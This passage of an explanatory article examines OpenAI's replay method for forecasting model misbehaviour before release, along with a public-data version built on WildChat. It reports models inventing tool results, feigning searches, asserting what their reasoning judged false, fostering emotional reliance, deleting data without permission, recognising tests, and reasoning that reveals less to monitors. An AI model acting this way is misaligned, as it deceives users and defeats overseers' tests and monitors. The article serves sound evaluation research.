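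The replay also predicts how often a behaviour will occur. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, that would mean a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. This is accurate enough for a developer to know whether to expect a handful of bad replies in 100,000 or several hundred.

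One of the best forecasts was for replies that misstated or invented a tool's results. GPT-5.2 had done this 65 times per 100,000 replies. A developer who expected the same rate from GPT-5.4 would have missed a threefold increase. The replay predicted 198, and the real rate was 207.

The audit would also have found a new behaviour, calculator hacking, before GPT-5.1's release. The model used its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. This result is encouraging, but the behaviour was fairly common and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit, so the method might have missed a subtler failure.

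### Forecasts that failed

Calculator hacking also produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would do it as often as GPT-5.2 would have given a forecast of 11, which is too low by a factor of about three.

The replay was more accurate than an assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours and less accurate for 9, and the study's main statistical test found no overall advantage (p = 0.66, where researchers usually look for a value below 0.05). Williams and colleagues point out that the replay was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. It was more accurate for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. But a developer learns which behaviours changed most only after release, and an assumption of no change is bound to do badly when the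 change is large.

The table gives some of the results as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Giving unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicated was false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
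| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first three rows are the closest to the harms alleged in lawsuits, and in all three the old model's rate was closer to the real rate than the forecast was. The differences for delusions and self-harm are small enough that chance may explain them. The result for emotional reliance is more worrying, because the forecast was for a slight fall and the real rate more than doubled. This error does not affect the 92% figure, because the comparison with difficult prompts did not include emotional reliance.

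To find the cause of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. A perfect replay would reproduce the rates from real use, so any gap must come from chance or from OpenAI's replay setup. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the public product, and they say they have since corrected this.

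Some of the error is unrelated to the new model. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, though the largest changes came between models. Updates to the system prompt and changes in what people ask may each explain part of this. The researchers conclude that future replays should probably use the most recent conversations available.

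The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved the replay and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. This second set, which was published, is a fair blind test, but OpenAI could not have used it to decide whether to release GPT-5.4. The March forecasts did not significantly outperform either the difficult prompts or the assumption of no change.

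The revised forecasts of rates beat those based on difficult prompts, but only narrowly (p = 0.047) after the researchers corrected a mistake that had made the difficult prompts look worse. They say this result should not count as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes. They also corrected a mistyped number that had favoured the replay over the assumption of no change. Reporting both corrections makes the rest of the study more credible.

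### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave better than it does with the public. When a carer asks about giving her mother a smaller dose, the model might ask which drug the mother takes if the question looks like part of a test, but approve the dose if it looks like a message from a tired daughter.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It classified 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests. For the traditional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved homework or users trying out the model's abilities.

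The researchers also examined the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In 0.12% of real conversations, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how somebody would grade or monitor it. In the traditional tests, the rate ranged from 0.84% to 76% and was highest in tests for scheming or cheating. The rates in replayed conversations were always within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

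This is strong evidence that GPT-5.2 could not easily distinguish a replay from real use. It is weaker evidence against other ways of testing the carer's question, because the traditional tests in the comparison were coding tasks, exam questions and scenarios designed to provoke misbehaviour. A message a red teamer wrote in the daughter's voice might look much more natural. OpenAI says many of its own tests also use real conversations and do not have this problem.

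Models do not always change their answers when they recognise a test, but OpenAI says this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. The problem may be growing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% and 50.6% of samples, at the two reasoning settings reported, when it was tested by Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, given this awareness and the short time Apollo had for testing.

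Replays may not remain convincing either. When OpenAI replayed coding tasks from its own staff, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Several models produced the original work, so Astra's reasoning may mention being evaluated more often in any setting. But replaying coding tasks also requires simulated tools, which give a model more chances to detect that something is wrong.

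### Replaying an agent's work

An agent is harder to replay because its actions have effects. If the carer's assistant could reach her mother's pharmacy account, a replay with real access might change the prescription. OpenAI therefore has a second model imitate what each tool would have returned. This simulator can consult the original conversation, a copy of the files as they were then, and a database of past tool responses. It can also read from some live services but cannot change them.

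To test how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed a judge model pairs of endings to the same task, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Without the extra information, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the rate was 49.5%, almost exactly chance. In the later Astra replays, which used a newer judge, the rate was 42.6%.

The tasks came from a subset of OpenAI's internal coding work for which the company had a complete copy of the code. A developer would find it much harder to reconstruct a pharmacy's records or a stranger's inbox, so the result may not carry over to agents that deal with third parties.

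### What a replay cannot see

The method is limited to failures that occur at least once in 200,000 messages, so a developer has to extrapolate to rarer ones or look for them with red teaming, which OpenAI still considers necessary.

The sample also omits a large part of ChatGPT's use. The researchers excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and people who do not allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The sample would therefore miss a carer who uploads a photograph of her mother's pills, or a teenager who uses a temporary chat to keep something from his parents.

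The study also covers only OpenAI's "Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for an August update to ChatGPT, OpenAI describes its lowest reasoning settings as covering "the vast majority of usage". The forecasts' accuracy may differ for the faster answers those settings produce.

Past conversations cannot show how people will use something new. If the next version of ChatGPT can read a patient's medical records, users may start asking it to interpret them, and no old conversation will contain the records. People may also trust a more capable model enough to bring it problems they would previously have taken to a doctor.

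Another limit is that none of the 20 behaviours the graders look for is bad medical advice, flattery or harm to a third party. The category for fabricated facts covers only statements that the model's own reasoning indicated were untrue, so an unintentional mistake about a dose would not count. A grader might flag a reply that told Stein-Erik Soelberg his suspicions were justified, for reinforcing paranoid beliefs, but it would have no category for a reply that took a user's side in an ordinary quarrel with his sister. The open-ended audit might find other problems, but the researchers designed it to look for new forms of misalignment.

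OpenAI says the method could track any behaviour, so the company could add a grader for advice about changing a dose. Since a random sample might include few such questions, it would probably have to pick out conversations about doses and replay those.

Even a perfect grader could judge only the text. Nobody acts on a replayed answer, and the check after release also covers only conversations, so neither the replay nor the check shows what happens after the chat.

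### A version for outside auditors

Outside auditors cannot see OpenAI's private conversations, but they can download WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Its users agreed to share their conversations in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. Forecasts from these replays were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, while guessing would be right about half the time.

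This average is surprisingly good for conversations about two years old or more, but it can hide large errors. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the analysis to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An auditor could use such a forecast to tell common failures from very rare ones, but probably not to notice that a failure's rate had doubled.

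Auditors usually cannot read a model's chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error in forecasts of misalignment rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error grew most, to about three times its size, in forecasts of how often a model concealed its uncertainty.

The public data worked much less well for six behaviours related to tools and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll say that the raw errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the others. This is hard to reconcile with the 3.6-fold average for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so the two figures probably come from different calculations. WildChat also has few long conversations. In about two-thirds of the sample the user wrote at most two messages, and 3% of the conversations consisted of a single greeting. An audit based on it would provide little information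 about users like Bowen Wan, who talked to ChatGPT for months.

With public data, anyone can run the same conversations through models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four developers, using GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an auditing tool made by Anthropic, and the two sets of results agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model, so the check does not rule out a shared bias.

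### Use since June 2026

OpenAI has continued to use the method. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), it replayed conversations from GPT-5.5 using GPT-5.6 Sol. It forecast that the new model would produce about 40% more forbidden sexual content and about 40% fewer bad replies in conversations about mental health, where the rate would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. The company used a lenient significance test and did not adjust for the number of comparisons, so if it made 20 comparisons and nothing had changed, about two would still look significant.

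The replay seems to have improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was 1.2-fold for forbidden content and 1.5-fold for misalignment. But these figures show only how well the replay imitates a model already in use. OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5 before releasing it, but according to the July card, it could not fairly check them because it had changed the replay so much in the meantime. OpenAI promises to prioritize such checks. Until it completes them, the study of GPT-5.4 remains the best evidence on whether the forecasts come true.

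In tests with simulated users, the share of acceptable replies about self-harm fell from 96.7% to 90.1% with the August update to ChatGPT, yet OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users. Replaying real conversations could have provided a useful third measurement, but the update's system card has no section on deployment simulation.

In September, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra. The monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of them, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well be safer in this kind of work, but the monitor may also have missed more of its misbehaviour. The monitor relies partly on the model's chain of thought, and OpenAI also reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. OpenAI treats the result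 mainly as evidence about its internal use of Astra.

No independent group seems to have published a test of the method. Outsiders could repeat the work with WildChat, but only a developer can compare a forecast with the replies its users later received.
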